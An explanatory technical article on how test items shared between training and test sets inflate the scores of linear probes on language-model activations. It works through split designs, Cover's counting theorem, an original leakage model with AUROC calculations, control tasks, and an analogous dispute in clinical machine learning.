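# Item-identity confounds in probe evaluation: what held-out items change

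## Probes, items and conditions

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether the prompt is harmful. Researchers fit probes to find out what information a model carries about its input. Developers have also begun to run them as monitors, because the model computes its activations anyway and a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. This work informed the safeguards on Google's Gemini models.

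Many studies present the same prompts to a model in several versions, for instance in English and in translation. The item-identity confound arises when a probe trained on one version of a prompt labels another version correctly without detecting harm. This can happen because the two versions produce similar activations, so weights that give the correct label for one also give it for the other.

### Activations and linear probes

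A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers, called its activations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses h_t^(ℓ)(x) for the vector at token position t after layer ℓ, when the model processes the text x. A simple probe needs one vector per prompt, so the experimenter picks a layer and takes either the vector at the last token or the mean over all tokens. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the paper's models, that vector has 3,584 entries at each of 28 layers.

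Linear probes go back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who fitted them to the layers of image-recognition networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. For the comparison to hold, training a probe's parameters must leave the model unchanged.

A linear probe is a weight vector w with one weight per activation. Its score for a prompt with activation vector x is the inner product w·x, the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a prompt lies along it. There are two common ways to obtain w.

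Logistic regression finds the weights by optimisation. It adds an offset b to the score and converts the result into an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The loss is −log p for each harmful training prompt and −log(1 − p) for each benign one, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss. Fitting adjusts w and b until the total loss stops falling, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small.

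The difference of class means needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the activations of the positive examples and subtract the average for the negative examples, giving θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. In an invented model with only two activations per prompt, two harmful training prompts have the vectors (4, 1) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 2), and two benign ones have (1, 2) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 2). The direction is (3, 0). A new prompt at (4, 7) scores 3 × 4 + 0 × 7 = 12, so its second activation doesn't affect the score.

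The difference of means and logistic regression both yield a linear probe. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses both and scores examples with the same inner product in each case, so it offers a clean comparison of the fitting methods. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference of means depends only on the class means, whereas logistic regression uses every training activation and can separate the classes better when their means are a poor guide. Marks and Tegmark describe a case that favours the difference of means. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature, and so away from the truth direction as well.

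Both kinds of probe have to be scored on test data, not on their own training prompts. With 200 prompts and 3,584 activations, some set of weights will fit almost any training labels perfectly, even random ones. Such weights exist whenever the 200 vectors are linearly independent. Balani and Panda call their own fit, with 450 prompts, deeply underdetermined for this reason, and they discard the in-sample score as uninformative.

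### AUROC

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive examples a classifier flags against the share of negative examples it flags, as the flagging threshold moves from strict to lenient. For medical tests, Eng (2005), in *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer*, interprets the area as the probability of correctly picking out the positive case when one positive and one negative case are drawn at random. For a probe, this is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one.

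The invented probe with direction (3, 0) can serve again. Two harmful test prompts at (5, 1) and (3, 4) score 15 and 9. Two benign test prompts at (4, 0) and (1, 6) score 12 and 3. There are four ways to pair a harmful prompt with a benign one:

| Harmful score | Benign score | Harmful prompt higher? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | yes |
| 15 | 3 | yes |
| 9 | 12 | no |
| 9 | 3 | yes |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair would count as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on a threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing probes but less informative about how a probe would behave in use. At a threshold of 10, this probe would flag one harmful prompt, miss the other and wrongly flag a benign one.

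### What a high score is usually taken to show

According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), researchers commonly infer from a probe's good performance that the model has learned information relevant to the property. They variously describe the representations as being of good quality, or the information in them as readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. Some also conclude that the model uses the information in its own task. Belinkov objects to this conclusion because the probe and the model are trained separately, and a correlation between activations and a label does not show what the model does with the information.

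Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, followed a common line of reasoning to study evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell a test from ordinary use. They took the difference between mean activations in testing and deployment contexts, selected layers by AUROC, and read the separation as a sign that the model represents the distinction internally. To rule out some simpler explanations, they also scored random directions and classifiers based on prompt length or special characters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that many prompts announce an evaluation and that the method has no rule for choosing among them.

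The inference has a weakness even if we set aside the question of use. Braun observes that a probe fitted to separate two sets of items will exploit any difference between them. Harmful and benign prompts differ in harm, but they may also differ in topic, length and vocabulary. When the test prompts have already appeared in training in some form, the identity of each prompt is another such difference.

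### The grid of items and conditions

An item is one underlying prompt, question or statement, whatever version it appears in. A condition is a version in which items appear, such as plain text, a translation or a different framing. The running example has 200 items, 100 harmful and 100 benign, in two conditions, English and a translation. They form a grid:

| Item | Label | English | Translation |
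|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | E1 | T1 |
| 2 | harmful | E2 | T2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 100 | harmful | E100 | T100 |
| 101 | benign | E101 | T101 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 200 | benign | E200 | T200 |

Each cell from E1 to T200 supplies one data row, which consists of an activation vector and a label. The grid therefore holds 400 data rows but only 200 items. Balani and Panda's grid is wider, with 450 English prompts and their translations into nine languages. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, used 100 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones on matching topics, in plain text and in encoded forms.

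All versions of an item have the same label. A request for help with a burglary is still harmful in French, so anyone who recognises T1 as a version of E1 also knows T1's label. This is not true of every dataset. In the example pair that Nguyen and colleagues print, the same question appears with the answer "(A)" as the positive entry and with "(B)" as the negative entry, so recognising the question would not help to tell them apart.

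### Three ways to test a probe on the grid

A row split assigns rows to the training and test sets at random, without keeping rows for the same item together. Suppose 320 of the 400 rows are used for training and 80 for testing. Each test row has one partner, the same item in the other language. Of the 399 rows that could be the partner, 320 are in the training set, so the chance that the partner is in the training set is 320/399, or about 80%. On average, then, the training set includes the items of about 64 of the 80 test rows, each with the correct label.

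An item split, also called a grouped split, assigns each item, with all its rows, to either the training set or the test set. Assigning 160 items to the training set, half of them harmful, and 40 to the test set again gives 320 training rows and 80 test rows, but both versions of an item are always in the same set.

Transfer divides the grid by column. A transferred probe is trained on all 200 English prompts and scored, without retraining, on all 200 translations.

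| Design | Training rows | Test rows | Test rows whose item is in training | Is the test condition new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row split | 320, both languages | 80, both languages | about 64 of 80 | no |
| Item split | 320, both languages | 80, both languages | 0 of 80 | no |
| Transfer | 200, English | 200, translation | 200 of 200 | yes |

Transfer is the most demanding of these designs in one respect, because a probe trained on plain text has to rely on something that both conditions share. Zhang and colleagues give a good reason for preferring it to a probe refitted on encoded prompts, which can succeed on any feature that distinguishes the harmful set from the benign set in encoded form, whether or not the model has recovered their content. But the two conditions also share item identity. As Zhang and colleagues note, transfer holds out the condition and not the items, and it is the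 only one of the three designs in which every test item is also in the training set.

A check for duplicate prompts will not reveal that training and test sets share items. A search for identical strings in the English prompts E1 to E200 and their translations T1 to T200 would normally find none, although the two columns contain the same 200 requests. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one of their training, validation and test sets. This is a sound rule, but when prompts come in several versions, it has to cover items. Holding out both the condition and the item requires training on the English versions of some items and testing on the translations of others.

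Measuring how much of a probe's score remains on new test items requires a point of comparison, and two candidates have confusingly similar names.

### Plaintext baseline and text-only baseline

The plaintext baseline is a probe's score on unseen items in their original wording. In the running example, an experimenter would train on the English versions of 160 items, test on the English versions of the other 40, and rotate the test set until every item has been tested once. The experimenter would then compare the probe's score in translation with this baseline.

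Balani and Panda obtain their English score by five-fold cross-validation, the rotation just described. For the other languages, they train on all the English prompts and test on translations of those prompts. The two scores therefore differ both in language and in whether the test items are new to the probe. Translation may lower the second score while item recognition raises it, so the gap between the scores could understate the effect of translation. The comparison cannot show whether recognition occurred in their probe.

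The text-only baseline is a classifier that is given the words of the prompt but no activations. Probes are compared with it because activations encode the prompt, and the prompt may reveal the label. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses a typical baseline, a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs, with less weight on words that are common everywhere. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares harmful-request probes with classifiers that use single words, word pairs or only the length of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats a classifier built on prompt features such as year, domain, length and keywords.

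Unlike the text-only baseline, the plaintext baseline uses a probe and the model's activations. If a probe's score on translations is close to the plaintext baseline, translation has barely lowered the score. If it is close to a text-only baseline on the same prompts, the activations have added little to the words. Papers use the term "plaintext baseline" differently. Zhang and colleagues reserve it for the rate at which a content guard, a model that labels text safe or unsafe, blocks unencoded prompts, and they report their probe's cross-validated plaintext score separately. Whatever it is called, a probe's plaintext score can serve as a reference for new items only if it was also measured on new items.

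## Why recognising an item can pass for reading a property

A probe can score higher on familiar items than on new ones only if its weights retain information about individual training items. Training on a few hundred prompts with several thousand activations each can leave a lot of this information in the weights. A theorem on linear classifiers explains why the weights can hold it, and a small model shows how it raises the score on another version of the same prompts.

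### Room to fit any labels

There are 16 ways to give each corner of a square one of two labels. In 14 of them, a straight line can separate the two classes. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ, so no straight line can separate them. If one corner is lifted out of the plane of the square, a flat plane can separate the classes under all 16 labellings.

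The general count bears the name of Thomas Cover, an information theorist who published it in a journal in 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already set it out in a report for the US Air Force, which credits numerous earlier proofs and traces their method to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. Take N points in d dimensions. A hyperplane, the counterpart of a flat plane in d dimensions, divides them into two classes. If it has to pass through the origin, the number of labellings it can separate is

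C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. An offset, such as the b in logistic regression, lets the hyperplane lie away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension. For the square, N is 4 and d is 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

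Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. A separable labelling of the existing points yields two new ones if one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of that hyperplane puts the point in either class. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(N, d−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

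When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N, the total number of labellings. Some linear probe can therefore fit even random labels on the 200 English prompts. Cover shows that half of all labellings are still separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions, so he puts the capacity of a linear classifier at two patterns per weight. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a common width for models with about eight billion parameters, that capacity is 8,192 prompts.

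Cover also asked what a perfect fit implies for a new point. He calls the point ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits the training data puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. For a random separable labelling, the probability of ambiguity is C(N, d)/C(N, d+1), which equals 1 whenever N is no larger than d. Every new prompt in the running example is therefore ambiguous, and in general every translation is too. The theorem does not predict that the translation T1 will get the label of its English original E1. Whether points cluster and which fitting hyperplane a training procedure produces could settle this, but Cover explicitly leaves both out.

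For a transferred probe, T1 lies closer to E1 than an unrelated prompt does, and common fitting methods give similar vectors similar scores. Zhang and colleagues note that their fit interpolates, meaning it gets every training label right, and that this makes recognition possible. How much recognition adds to the score depends on how similar T1 and E1 are.

### A model with one property and many items

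The following model and its formulas are an original calculation, not a result from a published paper. Let y be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. The activation vector of an English training prompt is

x = y·s·v + u.

Here v is the property direction, a vector of length 1 that is the same for all prompts, and s is the strength of the property. The item vector u stands for everything else about the prompt, such as its topic and wording. It has d entries, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and it has no relation to the label. The translation of the same prompt has the vector

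z = y·s·v + a·u + noise.

The share of the item vector that carries over to the translation is a. The noise has variance 1 − a² in each dimension, so a·u + noise has unit variance, like the item vector of a new prompt. At a = 1 the two versions have identical activations, and at a = 0 they share only the property. When there are many dimensions, a is also roughly the cosine similarity between the item parts of the two versions. With a = 0.2, the original accounts for only 4% of the variance in the item part of the translation.

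The probe is a difference of class means, fitted to n items, half of them harmful. Halving the difference leaves the order of the scores unchanged and gives the weight vector

w = s·v + g, where g = (1/n)·Σ yᵢuᵢ.

The sum runs over the training items. If there were infinitely many, g would vanish and w would point exactly along the property direction. With finitely many, g includes a small multiple of every training item's vector, with a plus sign for harmful items and a minus sign for benign ones. Each entry of g has variance 1/n, so its squared length is about d/n.

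An unseen item has the vector y·s·v + u′, where u′ is a new item vector. Its score w·(y·s·v + u′) averages about y·s², because g is almost at right angles to v. u′ adds noise to the score, with variance equal to the squared length of w, about s² + d/n.

For a seen item, the score has an additional systematic term, y·a·|u|²/n, which is the inner product of the surviving item vector a·u and its copy in the weights g. Since |u|² is close to d, this term shifts the score by about y·a·d/n, always towards the item's own label. The variance stays at about s² + d/n. Recognition consists of this inner product, and the probe stores no list of prompts.

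These means and variances determine the AUROC. If the class means are m and −m and both classes have variance σ², the score of a random harmful prompt minus that of a random benign one has mean 2m and variance 2σ². It is positive with probability Φ(√2·m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Substituting the two means gives

AUROC on unseen items ≈ Φ(√2·s² / √(s² + d/n))

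AUROC on seen items ≈ Φ(√2·(s² + a·d/n) / √(s² + d/n)).

The approximations are good at the sizes used here. With 4,096 dimensions, |u|² varies by about 2% from item to item, and with 200 items the overlap of g with v has a standard deviation of about 0.07.

### Worked numbers

When d = 4,096, n = 200 and a = 0.2, d/n is 20.48 and the seen-item scores correspond to the running example's transfer design.

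| Strength of the property | Unseen items | Seen items | Item memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| s = 2 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

With s = 0, the activations contain no information about harm, and the labels are effectively random. The probe still reaches 0.90 in a language it was not trained on. Each translation scores about 4.1 towards its own label, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. A researcher who saw only the 0.90 would probably conclude that the model represents harm the same way in both languages.

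With s = 2 the property is real, and the probe reads it well on new prompts. On seen prompts, the mean score for a harmful translation is about 8.1, of which 4.0 comes from the property and 4.1 from the item. The AUROC rises by only 0.12, from 0.87 on new prompts to 0.99 on seen ones, because it cannot go above 1. Item memory measured in AUROC therefore shrinks as the probe improves, even when recognition shifts the scores by the same amount. A gap this small may reflect as large a contribution from recognition as a rise from 0.50 to 0.90.

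The model also covers the case where translation destroys the property. Suppose s is 2 in English, but the translated prompts carry no trace of harm. The probe's mean score on seen translations is then the item part alone, 4.1, and its AUROC is about 0.88. The plaintext baseline for the same number of training items would be 0.87, so comparing the two AUROCs would wrongly suggest that translation had preserved the property.

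A row split leaks less than transfer in this model. About a fifth of the test rows have no partner in training, and each of the others has one partner, whose effect is diluted among 320 training rows. If the labels are again coin tosses, one per item, and a is 0.2, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.50 for an item split.

### More items, less overlap

Adding training items shrinks each item's copy in the weights. The table keeps d = 4,096 and a = 0.2 and changes only n.

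| Training items | s = 0, seen | s = 2, unseen | s = 2, seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| 200 | 0.900 | 0.874 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| 5,000 | 0.601 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The score on seen items in the last column hardly changes, while the score on unseen items rises from 0.73 to almost 1. As the number of training items grows, the probe shifts from relying mostly on recognition to relying mostly on the property, but its seen-item score is excellent throughout. A poor probe trained on 50 prompts and a very good one trained on 5,000 can therefore both have a high transfer score on familiar prompts.

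When s is 0, the formula for seen items reduces to Φ(a·√(2d/n)), so quadrupling the number of items halves the quantity inside Φ. The result therefore falls gradually, even past the point where Cover's guarantee ends. At 20,000 items, far beyond the 8,192 at which half of all labellings are separable, the formula still gives 0.55. A perfect fit is a warning that recognition is possible, but a probe can also recognise items without fitting them perfectly.

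The dependence on n also makes designs harder to compare. Holding out half of the 200 items leaves 100 for training, and at s = 2 this alone lowers the unseen score from 0.87 to 0.80. A researcher who subtracts that 0.80 from the score of a probe trained on all 200 items would count the effect of the smaller training set as item memory. Zhang and colleagues avoid this mistake by scoring the same probe on the encoded versions of both its training items and the held-out items.

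Reducing the overlap a between the versions lowers the seen score towards the unseen score, which does not change. With 200 items and no property, the seen score is 0.90 at a = 0.2, 0.74 at a = 0.1 and 0.63 at a = 0.05. This matters when a researcher ranks several conditions by their transfer scores. Adding invisible characters to a prompt may preserve more of its item vector than translating it does. If so, the ranking partly reflects how recognisable the prompts remain, regardless of what happens to the property.

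### Why real activations leak less

The model assumes that item vectors vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary a great deal in some directions and very little in most others. The participation ratio measures how many directions they effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions, the ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

The participation ratio equals the number of dimensions, d, when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. Three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2 effective dimensions.

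When s is 0, the participation ratio (PR) replaces d in the formula for seen items. The item's inner product with its own copy averages a·Σλ/n, and the scores have variance Σλ²/n. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives a·√(PR/n), so the AUROC is Φ(a·√(2·PR/n)). This assumes that the same share a survives in every direction.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the participation ratio in 12-layer transformers with 768 activations per layer, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The ratio dropped to roughly 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. For 200 items and a = 0.2, the formula gives 0.71 if all 768 dimensions count equally, 0.57 for a participation ratio of 70 and 0.53 for a ratio of 10. Leakage on this scale would be hard to tell from chance in a study with 200 prompts.

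Larger models need not have more effective dimensions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) extracts two subspaces from the activations of eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the participation ratio in these subspaces does not rise with model width. If the same holds for the item vectors of a probing dataset, using the full width of 4,096 in the worked example greatly overstates the leakage from a difference-of-means probe.

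These low numbers call for some caution, because Oskin measured the activations of running text, and a set of 200 prompts on many topics may spread differently. Measuring the ratio on the prompts themselves is also difficult, because 200 vectors can show at most 199 directions of variation, even if the activations vary in more. *Intention Collapse* (2026) deals with this problem by recomputing the ratio on subsets of 25 to 200 examples and comparing its trends with those of other estimators of dimension.

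Leakage also depends on the choice of probe. A difference of means gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so its leakage depends on the participation ratio. Logistic regression can also use directions with little variance, which the participation ratio barely counts. It must do so if it fits all the labels of 200 randomly labelled prompts, because by Cover's count a hyperplane in 70 dimensions could almost never separate them. If those directions persist when the condition changes, such a probe can recognise many more items than the ratio would suggest.

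### When leakage lowers the score

So far, both versions of an item have had the same label. In general, the item part of the score pulls the test row towards the label that its partner had in training. If the two labels agree, the pull is in the right direction. If they are opposite, a·d/n changes sign and the formula becomes

AUROC ≈ Φ(√2·(s² − a·d/n) / √(s² + d/n)).

The score falls below chance whenever a·d/n exceeds s². One prompt from the running example, a request for advice on breaking into a neighbour's house, illustrates the possible cases.

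Suppose first that the probe is meant to detect harm. The training set contains an English request, E1, labelled "harmful", and the test set contains its translation, T1, with the same label. T1 scores higher because it resembles E1, and a higher score is correct for T1 whether or not the probe detects harm. The leakage therefore raises the AUROC, as in all the numbers above.

Suppose the probe is meant to detect whether a prompt is a translation, so E1 is labelled "original" and T1 "translation". If E1 is in the training set, its copy in the weights pulls T1 towards the wrong label, "original". Suppose the training set contains one randomly chosen version of each of the 200 prompts and the test set contains the other. With d = 4,096 and a = 0.2, the AUROC is 0.10 when s is 0. At s = 2, the probe would score 0.87 on new prompts, but here it scores 0.49 because the pull of the items almost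 exactly cancels the effect of the property. Language is probably easy enough to read that the probe would still detect it, but it might miss a subtler difference between versions, such as a change of framing.

A row split produces the same effect through selection. When E1 and T1 are both in the training set with opposite labels, the shared parts of their item vectors cancel out in w. When only E1 is in the training set, the shared part stays in w, and T1 must be in the test set, where that part pushes its score toward E1's label, which is wrong for T1. For 320 training rows and 80 test rows, with a = 0.2 and s = 0, the calculation gives about 0.20.

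Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, attributes a below-chance score to this mechanism. The probe labelled single replies as chosen or rejected by a human judge, and the two replies in each pair shared a conversation but had opposite labels. Test replies tended to receive the label of their partner in the training set, which was the wrong one. A probe that had learned nothing would score close to 0.5, so a score consistently well below that means the probe has learned something about the test items that leads it to the wrong label.

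The same thing can happen with larger groups. For example, a dataset might contain ten prompts about locks, five harmful and five benign. If a random split puts four harmful and two benign prompts in the training set, one harmful and three benign prompts remain for the test. A probe that has learned to associate locks with harm will then be wrong about most of them. When a topic is exactly balanced, a majority of one label in training leaves a majority of the other in the test set, even though no prompt appears twice.

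Opposite labels do not lower the test score when the vectors are also opposite. This happens when each row is the difference between two versions and the dataset contains every difference once with each sign. For the burglary request, one row is E1 − T1, labelled "English first", and the other is T1 − E1, labelled "translation first". A linear probe without an offset gives the two rows outputs of equal size and opposite sign, since w·(T1 − E1) = −w·(E1 − T1). If it classifies the training row correctly, it must also classify the mirrored row in the test set correctly.

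In the model, a is −1 and the labels differ, so the two minus signs cancel and the item part pushes the score toward the correct label at full strength. When both rows are in training, their contributions to w add up instead of cancelling. Kirin's second probe, which compared the two replies in a pair, had this arrangement, and its score was far too high. The symmetry prevented the probe from favouring whichever reply came first, but under a row split it also made a mirrored test row no harder than the training row it came from.

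## Tests that shuffle the labels

Training a probe on random labels can test whether it recognises items. If a coin toss decides whether prompt 1 counts as "harmful", the prompt's content doesn't predict its label. The probe can then label the translation T1 reliably only by matching it to the English original E1, and this works only if both versions have the same random label. Several published controls don't meet this condition, so the probe scores at chance whether or not it recognises items.

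### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes an early version of this test, used to study grammar in language models. It distinguishes word types, the distinct words of a vocabulary, from word tokens, their individual occurrences in a text. The main task was to predict each token's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its activations. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word type and gave it to every token of that type, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn the random tag of "pizza" only from training sentences that contain the word, and it can apply the tag later only if it can identify the word from the activations. The best possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

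Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was 0.1 points better on the real task but far better at memorising words. Cutting the hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6%, while its real-task accuracy fell only to 97.2%.

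Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. They suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

In the terms used for prompts, a word type is an item and its tokens are the versions. The 71.2% shows that even a linear probe can recognise many items and recall arbitrary labels for them. We can't use it to calculate how much of the 97.2% comes from memorisation and how much from reading grammar, because a probe that can memorise words may not need to do so to reach 97.2%.

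*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they look little like language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, and because the best model for them is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a prompting method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper explains that the language model may do some of the memorising, so the control score does not measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the code needed to transmit the labels, which avoids the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

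*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between input sequences and finds that control accuracy stays at the baseline, while most of the real probes come close to 100%. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. That definition leaves out the rule that all tokens of a word share one label. Without that rule, a probe can't memorise anything that would help on the test set.

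### The dispute over medical classifiers

Medical researchers faced the same problem with patients instead of words. A phone or wearable sensor yields many records per person, and every record from a person with Parkinson's disease has the same diagnosis. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) compared record-wise splits (row splits) with subject-wise splits, which keep each person's records together.

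They give an invented example with four people who always walk at the same speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed predicts the disease poorly, and a classifier tested on a person it has not seen is right about half the time. With ten records per person and a record-wise split, the classifier is always right, because only one person walks at 0.4 metres per second and that person is healthy.

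Saeb and colleagues then re-analysed a public dataset of 30 people who carried a phone while they performed six activities, such as walking and sitting. With record-wise splits, the error was about 2%, even with only two people. With subject-wise splits, it was 27% with two people and two folds, fell to 9% with 30 people, and levelled off at around 7% with more folds. Every person performed all six activities, so a classifier could not infer the activity from the person's identity alone. The gap probably reflects how each individual walks or sits, which a classifier can learn only from that individual's records.

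Their simulation comes closer to the prompt case, because each simulated person has a single diagnosis. It generates each feature of each record as

feature = a·β + b·u + c·v + d·ε.

Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a random value shared by all of a person's records, v varies from record to record, and ε is a small amount of further noise. The first term corresponds to the property in the previous section's model, and the second to the item vector. Saeb and colleagues set a to 0.5 and d to 0.1, varied b and c from 0 to 2, and simulated 4 to 32 people with 10 features and 100 records each. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on half the data. To find the true error, they tested every trained classifier on ten newly simulated people.

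The subject-wise error stayed close to the true error, while the record-wise error was far too low. Increasing the differences between people (b) sharply raised the subject-wise error but barely affected the record-wise error when there were few people. The gap between the two errors narrowed as the number of people grew, much as leakage falls when there are more prompts.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers on predicting clinical outcomes from such devices, and found that 28 used record-wise splits. Among the 47 papers with usable accuracies, the median error was 5.6% for record-wise splits and 13% for subject-wise ones. The papers covered different diseases and used different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the simulation.

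Two reviewers of the study published their reservations in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little accepted that classifiers can learn identity but disputed the remedy of holding out whole people. If each person's records cluster around that person's own values, leaving out a person removes a region of the data from training. The training and test sets then have different distributions, and the classifier may underfit, missing a pattern it could have learned from the full data. Subject-wise error could therefore be too high, and record-wise error might not be too low. In the Parkinson's speech data he used as an example, each left-out person's distribution of one feature differed significantly from that of everyone else.

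Little also noted that a subject-wise split does not remove other confounds, such as an age difference between patients and younger healthy volunteers. He advised running both splits, treating an unexpected gap between their results as a possible sign of an identity confound, and removing the confound itself.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, thought the intended use should determine how the data are split. A diagnostic method for new patients needs new patients in the test set, but a forecast for a known patient may draw on that patient's past. Saeb and colleagues similarly replied that a record-wise split would let a classifier diagnose Parkinson's from the length of a person's nose. *Machine Learning Models for Parkinson Disease*, a later systematic review, still reports that the two sides differ. A harm probe that has to judge unlabelled requests is like the diagnostic method, so Varoquaux's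 criterion favours holding out items.

### Shuffling labels patient by patient

Comparing the two splits could not settle the argument, because recognition and underfitting both predict a gap. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, kept the record-wise split and changed the labels instead. Their test has five steps:

1. Divide the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring whose they are.
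2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that each person gets one new label for all of their records in both sets.
3. Train a new classifier on the training records and their new labels.
4. Compute its AUROC on the test records, using their new labels as the correct answers.
5. Keep the division from step 1 and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The shuffled labels are unrelated to disease but still consistent for each person. A classifier that cannot recognise people will produce AUROCs scattered around 0.5, so AUROCs centred well above 0.5 show that it can. The same runs also test whether the classifier detects the disease. The p-value is the share of shuffled AUROCs at least as high as the AUROC with the real diagnoses. A small p-value means the real diagnoses are easier to predict than arbitrary labels attached to the same people.

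A second test checks whether the shift from 0.5 could be due to chance. It shuffles the features across all records, which breaks their link to individual people, and recomputes the median shuffled AUROC. In the synthetic examples, this took 1,000 feature shuffles with 300 label shuffles each, or 300,000 trained classifiers. Chaibub Neto and colleagues offer a shortcut that compares the median with the known distribution of the AUROC under chance. A small p-value from this shortcut is good evidence of recognition, but a large one does not rule it out.

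Their synthetic data had 20 people with 10 to 20 records each. In one dataset, disease had no effect and each person's successive records resembled one another. The AUROC was 0.80 with a record-wise split and 0.57 with a subject-wise split. With shuffled labels, the median record-wise AUROC was 0.77 (p = 0.30), so recognition accounts for nearly all of the 0.80. In a dataset with a disease effect, the AUROC rose to 0.97 record-wise and 0.95 subject-wise, and none of the 10,000 shuffled runs matched the real record-wise score.

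A slight shift can occur without an identity confound. In another dataset, people differed only through the disease, yet the shuffled median was 0.55. A random relabelling seldom splits the real patients exactly in half. If most of them happen to get the label "case", this holds in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that separates patients from healthy people gains a small advantage. The effect shrinks as the number of people grows. For 200 prompts, a probe that separated harmful from benign perfectly but detected nothing else would average about 0.53 under shuffled labels.

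The real data came from mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease performed tasks on an iPhone. Chaibub Neto and colleagues selected 11 patients and 11 age-matched controls with at least 100 records each. On voice recordings with a record-wise split, the classifier's AUROC was 0.952 with the real diagnoses, and the median was 0.954 with shuffled ones. With a subject-wise split, the classifier could not detect the disease.

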